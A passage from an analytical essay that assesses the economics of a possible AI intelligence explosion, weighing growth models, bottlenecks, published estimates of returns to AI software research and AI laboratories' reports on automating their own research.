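where A is technology, S is research effort, λ measures crowding and β measures depletion. Now suppose that research capacity depends on technology, so that S = A^γ. The new term γ (gamma) is the percentage by which research capacity rises when technology improves by 1%. Substituting it gives

growth of A = α × A^(λγ − β)

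If λγ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves, with no increase in outside inputs. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λγ is smaller, growth slows. Depletion therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration only if it is strong enough to offset the new research capacity.

When λγ exceeds β, the equation gives hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and technology reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Thorstad points out that hyperbolic growth is a demanding assumption. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

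The effect of better technology on growth depends heavily on β. If λ and γ are both 1, doubling the level of technology also doubles research capacity, and the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − β). The growth rate then falls to about a fifth of its old value if β is 3.4, the estimate for the American economy, but rises about 1.7-fold if β is 0.2, the estimate for chip density.

The chip data are thus a poor example for Thorstad's argument, because the 18-fold fall in research productivity accompanied a roughly two-million-fold rise in density. His point about compounding also applies to research capacity. Over ten doublings, a β of 0.2 cuts research productivity to a quarter. But if research capacity doubles each time, it increases about a thousandfold, and growth ends up roughly 250 times as fast.

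Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the explosion argument, does a similar calculation for chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months when the researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers are instead programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This ignores the large increase in the number of chip researchers that Moore's law required. But if we allow for that increase with a β of 0.2, the first three doublings take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and the total only rises to about 42 months.

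Yudkowsky does not believe the figure of 36 months, and the figure of 42 months is not credible either. Both are calculated as if new chips replaced old ones immediately and factories took no time to build. Thorstad adds that the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. A field near its physical limits will not keep the β it had when it was far from them. The calculation does show, however, that the *measured* decline in chip research productivity would hardly slow such a feedback.

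### Why the two values of β are not rivals

The comparison sets γ to 1 for both chips and the economy, but doubling chip density and doubling TFP may add different amounts of research capacity. It therefore doesn't show that an explosion is likely in chips and impossible in the economy.

The choice of units affects γ as well as β. If engineers measured chips by the fineness of their lines instead of by density, β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. But doubling the fineness quadruples the density, so γ would also double, from 1 to 2, and λγ/β would still be 5. We therefore can't use β to judge whether progress will accelerate without a γ in the same units. For AI, finding γ means asking how much useful research an improvement makes possible.

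For the whole economy, γ could well be above 1. When TFP rises, people also invest in more machines, so doubling TFP eventually more than doubles output. If capital earns a third of income, output rises about 2.8-fold. An economy that spent a constant share of output on AI researchers at a constant price would then have a γ of about 1.5. That is still far below 3.4, but γ would be higher if AI researchers also became cheaper as technology improved.

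γ also starts low and rises as AI takes over more of the work. While AI supplies a tenth of research capacity and humans supply the rest, making the AI twice as productive raises the total by only 10%, which is equivalent to a γ of about 0.14. With λ at 1, that is too small to outweigh even a β of 0.2. The same β can therefore mean slowing growth when people do most of the research and accelerating growth once machines do.

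### The population feedback before 1960

Something like this feedback may already have operated for thousands of years, with people in place of AI systems. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, which he labels very speculative, illustrates this with an equation that the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in 1960. The equation fitted estimates of world population from ancient times to von Foerster's own day. It also predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, though he meant that prediction partly as a joke.

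For most of history, people had about as many children as the food supply could support, so better farming led to a larger population rather than lasting gains in income. A larger population had more potential inventors, so technology improved faster, which made the population grow faster. World population barely rose between 2000 BC and 1000 BC, but doubled between 1910 and 1960.

In the terms used above, population took the place of S, and γ was the percentage by which population rose when technology improved by 1%. It was probably well above 1. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less to the harvest than the last. If a third of farm income goes to landowners and two thirds to workers, doubling the level of technology lets the population grow eightfold before income per person falls back to where it started, so γ is 3. If landowners receive a quarter, γ is 4, which would outweigh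 even a β of 3.4.

The world economy's doubling time similarly shortened for thousands of years, then stopped shortening around 1960. By then people in rich countries were having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Higher productivity brought higher incomes instead of more people, and γ fell towards zero. Tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but, as Slate Star Codex puts it, "tractors can't invent things". With AI, higher incomes could again lead to more researchers, because people could spend the money on AI systems that do research.

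The ancient data are too rough to establish the theory. Estimates of world population thousands of years ago involve a lot of guesswork, and Alexander concedes that his case depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. British data, which are better, fit much less well. A long acceleration could also have other causes, such as trade and writing, which made it easier to learn from inventors elsewhere.

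Even so, the history shows that using up the easier discoveries does not always slow progress. People had been making them for thousands of years, and technology still improved faster. But Thorstad uses the same population figures to show that a trend that looks unstoppable can flatten within decades. The feedback between technology and population ended because more technology no longer led to more people, not because of a sudden shortage of ideas. An AI feedback could end similarly if better AI no longer led to more research, for instance because chip factories or power stations took too long to build.

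### Yudkowsky on returns to thinking

Yudkowsky frames the question in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He compares it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split other atoms, and the outcome depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to. If k was below 1, the reaction died away. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and a bomb has a k of around 2.3.

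His evidence that thinking brings large returns comes from human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer for each one. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and it did not require a brain a hundred times larger. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

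A more careful version of the argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, a smaller brain could have provided the same mental ability with less energy. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra brain tissue had become more valuable. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "software" raised the returns to more hardware.

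This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns in the range between apes and humans. It is much weaker evidence about machines far beyond humans because, as Thorstad argues against Chalmers, favorable returns over one range do not show what returns will be beyond it. Evolution also selects for survival and reproduction rather than invention, so a slightly larger brain might have been worth the energy it used because it helped people outwit rivals who also had larger brains.

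Yudkowsky accepts much of Chollet's account of recent science, and suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment produces roughly constant progress each year. But he attributes this mainly to social factors that dilute the average researcher's contribution. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), he blames bureaucracy and doubts that a single unified AI would suffer from it. If he is right, part of what looks like a high β is an organisational problem that AI might avoid. However, he does not measure how large that part is, and bureaucracy cannot easily explain why drugs for high blood pressure came before drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

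The reply also says that a graph of world GDP refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems achieve only linear progress. GDP has grown exponentially, but so has the research effort behind it. Semi-endogenous growth theory predicts exponential growth under those conditions, and the graph is not evidence that growth would accelerate if the outside effort stopped rising.

### Whether intelligence has returns of its own

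Another version of the objection concerns intelligence rather than the supply of discoveries. Doubling an AI's computing power may not double its ability to do research. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, compares machine design with chess, where each addition of computing power improves play by less. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth would be only slightly faster than linear.

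Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Thorstad adds that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

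Such comparisons depend heavily on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Measuring weather forecasts by their average error would give another impression. None of these scales measures how much an improvement helps with further research, which is what γ describes. Still, the comparisons make it unsafe to assume that a million times more computing power is equivalent to a million times more researchers.

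### How the slowest step limits automated research

Another obstacle, besides depletion, is that AI may speed up only some of the tasks that make up research. Both sides of this debate cite *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In its model, as in several others, automating the production of ideas could have especially powerful effects on growth, because ideas help to produce more ideas. But the chapter stresses that the tasks nobody can speed up may end up limiting growth. In Thorstad's version of the argument, if nine tenths of a process can be sped up but the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

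Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with six months of reading, planning and analysis followed by six months of waiting for an experiment. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes six months, so it is at most twice as fast. An AI a million times more intelligent would do no better, unless it could shorten the experiment or manage without it.

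Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds this idea into a fuller model, in which research is a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks AI can perform, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks is set by θ (theta), a number that determines how the output of separate tasks combines into progress. At θ = 1, great success at one task makes up for poor results at another, while at θ = −1, as in Amdahl's law, the weakest tasks count for much more.

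In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found that θ was below zero everywhere and about −1 in the typical field. With θ at −1 and a third of research spending going to machines and other non-labour inputs, the model gives these limits:

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44-fold |
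| All of the tasks that machines already do | 2.25-fold |
| All of those, plus a quarter of the tasks people now do | 4-fold |
| All of those, plus 90% of the tasks people now do | 225-fold |

These limits are higher than Amdahl's law would give, because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. In the second row, removing the machine tasks makes research 1.5 times as fast, and moving the third of the budget they used to the other tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. The second gain is possible only if money can speed up the remaining tasks. More technicians can prepare samples sooner, but they cannot make a five-year clinical trial finish in one year.

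The table also shows why the share of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does a few of them. For research to become ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers now do, however good it was at those tasks. If it took over 80%, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as now to achieve the same speedup. Jones gives computers as a precedent. They can solve in a minute an equation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

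Jones estimated θ from differences among the people in research teams, so the estimate may not apply to differences between people and machines. The model also takes the list of tasks as given, but a sufficiently capable AI might replace an experiment with a simulation, or choose ten quick experiments instead of one slow one. MIRI relies on this possibility when it guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, with no faster access to the physical world, might make progress 50 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, that speedup requires that less than 2% of research time be spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, which may be plausible for pure mathematics and some software but not for drug research or particle physics.

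### Bottlenecks and the acceleration condition

Bottlenecks and depletion together limit how much AI can speed up research. In Jones's model the research budget is fixed, so better technology doesn't lead to more research, and AI provides only a one-off increase in speed. Depletion then gradually cancels that increase. With a β of 3.4, a tenfold acceleration wears off once technology is about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, while with a β of 0.2 it would last until a 100,000-fold gain. More capable researchers can therefore achieve a great deal without setting off an explosion, though harder problems slow them down much sooner when β is high.

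Adding the feedback makes acceleration possible, but bottlenecks lower γ as AI improves. Suppose that half of AI research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the AI and the other half does not speed up at all. At first, a 1% better AI makes research 0.5% faster. Once the AI is ten times better, nearly all the research time goes to the half that it cannot speed up, and another 1% improvement makes research only 0.09% faster. With λ at 1 and a β of 0.2, growth accelerates until the AI is four times better, when it is about 21% faster than at the start. Growth then slows, and is about 21% slower than at the start by the time the AI is a hundred times better.

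In this example, even very mild depletion prevents an explosion because the bottleneck has already removed most of the feedback. The result changes if AI also keeps taking over the slow half. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on whether AI automates the remaining tasks before they take up most of the time.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will get around bottlenecks. MIRI argues that intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles, which is why the world economy kept growing when it ran short of some input. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agrees that AI can speed up problem-solving, but expects every improvement in one part of a system to make another part the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly forecasts that models will become central to how AI companies develop their successors, but that friction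 will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. Economic history partly supports both sides, since people got around most bottlenecks but often took decades to do so, and the result since 1960 has been steady growth rather than acceleration.

An explosion in AI capability also need not produce one in the economy. Software research may consist almost entirely of thinking and computing, while housing, medicine and energy depend on slower physical work. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back total growth. Even a change far short of an explosion could have large effects. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

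## Measured returns to research in AI itself

For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3, but most of the inventions behind that figure, such as better harvesters, do nothing to increase the supply of AI researchers. Better AI software does increase it, because if a new algorithm halves the computation that an AI system needs, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Once those copies do all the research, γ is 1, and progress accelerates without outside help if r is above 1.

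The technology to measure is therefore algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is 1.5. If efficiency growth is slowing, the ratio overstates r, because efficiency is growing faster than the growth of effort can sustain.

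In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how much depends on r. They imagine that AI has just taken over all AI research, that the stock of computers is fixed, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, and progress slows. Even at 0.7, AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so an r below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows a year of very fast progress.

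### Estimates from five kinds of software

The first careful estimates came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each update gains. The study converted those points into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83.

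For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used that single observation to narrow it.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.08 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
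| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |

The range for chess follows from its standard error of 0.15. SAT solvers are the only case where the whole range lies above 1, and these programs have little in common with modern AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Chess is also the field where Erdil and colleagues could show statistically that more effort brought more progress. Dividing the two growth rates would have substantially overstated r for chess, which is a reason to distrust that shortcut in other fields.

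The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision estimate is based on the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate on how much practice a system needs. Neither measures how many copies of a system a laboratory could run on its computers, so an r above 1 in these fields doesn't strictly satisfy the condition for acceleration.

Later forecasts often build on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy, uses a default of 1.25 for software, citing the 2024 study. Its agreement with other forecasts is therefore not independent evidence.

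### From image recognition to language models

Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both.

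They start from the estimate of r for computer vision, which is 1.4. They suggest that r could be up to twice as high because developers also improve models after the main training, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them tools. They also suggest that it could double again because efficiency figures don't capture entirely new abilities. Their resulting range is about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but neither is based on a measurement of r.

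They also consider algorithms outside AI. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of around 4. But nearly half of the types scarcely improved, so their r was close to zero. A field could easily be in that half, even though the median r is high.

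Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models directly. Measuring research effort by the number of published papers, they got an r of 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. They also outlined a calculation from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, its computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, r is about 0.96.

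Changing the measure of effort thus halves the estimate and moves it across the threshold. Counts of published papers miss much of the work done inside companies, while counts of OpenAI's staff and computers leave out everyone else whose ideas the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

### Whether experiments need more computers

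An r above 1 causes an explosion only if extra AI researchers can replace every input to research. But researchers also need computing power to train models that test their ideas, and a software explosion by definition happens on a fixed stock of computers. If experiments account for two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only 26%, which lowers γ from 1 to a third. Ho and Whitfill point out that all their estimates would then fall by two thirds, to below 1.

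Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware would slow progress, so they cut their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which has a geometric mean of about 1. They give several reasons for not cutting it further. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. And a large staff of AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

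Those reasons are much weaker if laboratories need to experiment on models nearly as large as their biggest ones. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient halves the computing needed for a large experiment, but the laboratory will probably use the same algorithm to build a more capable model. Experiments on that model then take as much computing as before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computers. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If one input can easily replace the other, laboratories should have moved strongly towards computing. They did, and each 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee.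 A figure above 1% means researchers and computers are good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which progress depends on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require research to become easier as AI advances, and in that case human researchers could start one without help from AI.

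Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing that laboratories used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing and final training runs only 10%. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

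The more optimistic result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the 2.6% fell to 0.9%, just below the dividing line. Their study shows what economists would need to measure, but it changes the odds of an intelligence explosion very little.

### How many researchers can work at once

Another difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computers, is that the idea production function assumes doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

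Duplicated research is nearly worthless, so extra researchers help only to the extent that they can work on different tasks and combine their results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

The outcome after automation depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. With fixed inputs, an r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to guarantee an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

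AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since each new copy starts with the same knowledge and can share its code and records at once. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks an intelligence explosion is likely. AI systems could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and developers could eventually make their thinking more varied than people's.

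There is a little experimental evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

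That suggests simply buying more AI labour soon stops helping, at least on a task people have already worked on for a long time. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and it can't separate crowding from depletion. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same problem for the same length of time, which would separate the two.

### Following an improvement around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to avoid specifying exactly how researchers, computers and AI combine. They follow a small improvement in algorithms around a loop: more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the improvement comes back larger than it started. With each step expressed as the percentage gain from a 1% increase in the previous quantity, the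 condition is

(gain in capability from efficiency) × (gain in research effort from capability) × r > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. To turn points into percentages, they treat one point as a fixed proportional gain in capability. Among past models, doubling training computation was associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. To calculate r, they assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives exactly 1.

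With these figures, progress accelerates if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. For progress to accelerate, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. The estimate starts in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, and studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By the time of Opus 4.8, the score had risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Reaching the threshold would have required a factor of around ten. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, so each improvement led to a further improvement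 little more than half as large.

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the 9% is an average and that the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised this to four times, the gain per point would have been about 5% in the first half and 13% in the second, close to the 15% threshold. An average below 15% is therefore weak evidence about the most recent models.

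The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold when improvements made after the main training are included. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The same 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but its result depends on which published growth rate one uses.

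It also leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in money to buy more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop but don't try to measure it. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if the loop through software alone is too weak to cause this by itself, though companies would first have to build more chips and data centres.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

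The loop requires only that AI become better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to AI research, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making a program run faster. In that case, progress in algorithms, and perhaps in mathematics and programming, could accelerate while AI made only ordinary progress at managing a building site or treating patients.

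The choice of test therefore matters. A laboratory might see AI improve rapidly on tests of algorithm design and conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun, even though the systems had gained little in other fields. Narrow progress can also lead to broad progress. An AI system searching only for faster algorithms might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them in almost every field.

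AI may also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. The others would then become the bottleneck, so progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some processes are close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

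Most evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own research, and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

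Other company figures suggest the same thing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its models released in 2025 did better than its staff half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

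None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Lines of code are a poor guide to discoveries, especially when AI makes code easy to write. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and a 100-fold rise could mean the share rose from 0.1% to 10%. Survey estimates of productivity gains also vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

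Anthropic also says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is compatible with large gains for individual engineers. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%. Over the 16 points on the capabilities index, that is a gain of about 3% per point instead of 9%, which would put the loop much further below the threshold.

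Anthropic has an interest in showing that its products are powerful, and perhaps also in reassuring regulators that progress is under control. The finding of no sustained acceleration is somewhat more credible because it makes Claude look less impressive, but nobody outside the company can examine the data behind it either.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published the most recent estimate in late October 2026. He drops the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run on tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency, or by taking over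 tasks that only people could do before, which he calls capability.

An intelligence explosion requires AI both to become cheaper and to take over more tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it only takes over more tasks, the same computers have to cover more work, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and the lower one determines whether an explosion occurs.

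For efficiency, he combines four estimates and concludes that the computation needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while AI laboratories' staff grows about 2.4-fold. He estimates a return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the longest task that AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, and attributes a little under half of the trend to better software. His estimate of the return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

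When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He stresses that this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the growth of research effort included computing, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

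The estimated return for capability may also be too high. On Tadepalli's figures, the share of research that only people can do falls by about 70% every six months. In Anthropic's index, the share that Claude does not lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August 2026. Using that slower rate would lower the return to about 0.8. The comparison is rough, because AI may be able to do work that Anthropic has not yet handed over to it, and six months is a short period. Still, capability could also be what prevents an explosion, even though efficiency has the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's draws.

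The growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other source. His four estimates of it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year in logarithmic terms. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without later inventions. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from methods that help more as models get larger, and only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on size.

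That result matters especially for a software explosion, in which the supply of computers would stop growing. If algorithms improved at only 0.09 a year, the return for efficiency would be about 0.1, and progress would quickly fade. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computers every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found methods that suit small models. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms, which could help settle the question.

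## Whether progress depends on social structure more than on intelligence

Most models of an intelligence explosion describe research in terms of the number of researchers, their ability and the number of computers they have. They leave out social structure, meaning the institutions, incentives, norms and networks through which people organise research and use its results. Some critics think this omission matters more than depletion.

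Their criticism contains two separate claims. The first is that research productivity fell because people organise research badly or make poor use of it, so a better understanding of social structure could raise productivity again. The second is that a more intelligent machine would achieve little unless it also understood institutions and could change them. Either claim could be true without the other. If a bad grant system had caused the decline, an intelligent machine might design a better one. And even if every laboratory worked perfectly, a city council could still refuse to build what the engineers had designed.

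The diagnosis is right only if organisation affects what researchers achieve and has also become worse. Good evidence for the effect comes from studies in which the conditions of research changed but the scientists' ability did not. Those studies provide much less evidence on whether organisation has become worse.

### Grants that tolerate failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists who worked under different funding rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change projects freely and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly pays for projects that applicants have described in advance, and scientists whose projects fail struggle to get their grants renewed.

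HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so the study compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to those with similar records and looked at how each group's output changed over time. It estimated that an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. It also led them to publish 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking more risks.

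HHMI also pays more than a typical NIH grant, so research productivity rises by less than output does. If an appointment raised a scientist's total budget by half, 39% more papers would mean about 7% fewer papers per dollar, though top papers per dollar would still rise by 31%. HHMI's judges may also have seen promise that isn't visible in a publication record, and the HHMI name may attract citations. HHMI offers a longer horizon, more freedom and more money together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the same freedom would help an average scientist as much.

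### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the American life sciences. Among 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, they found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

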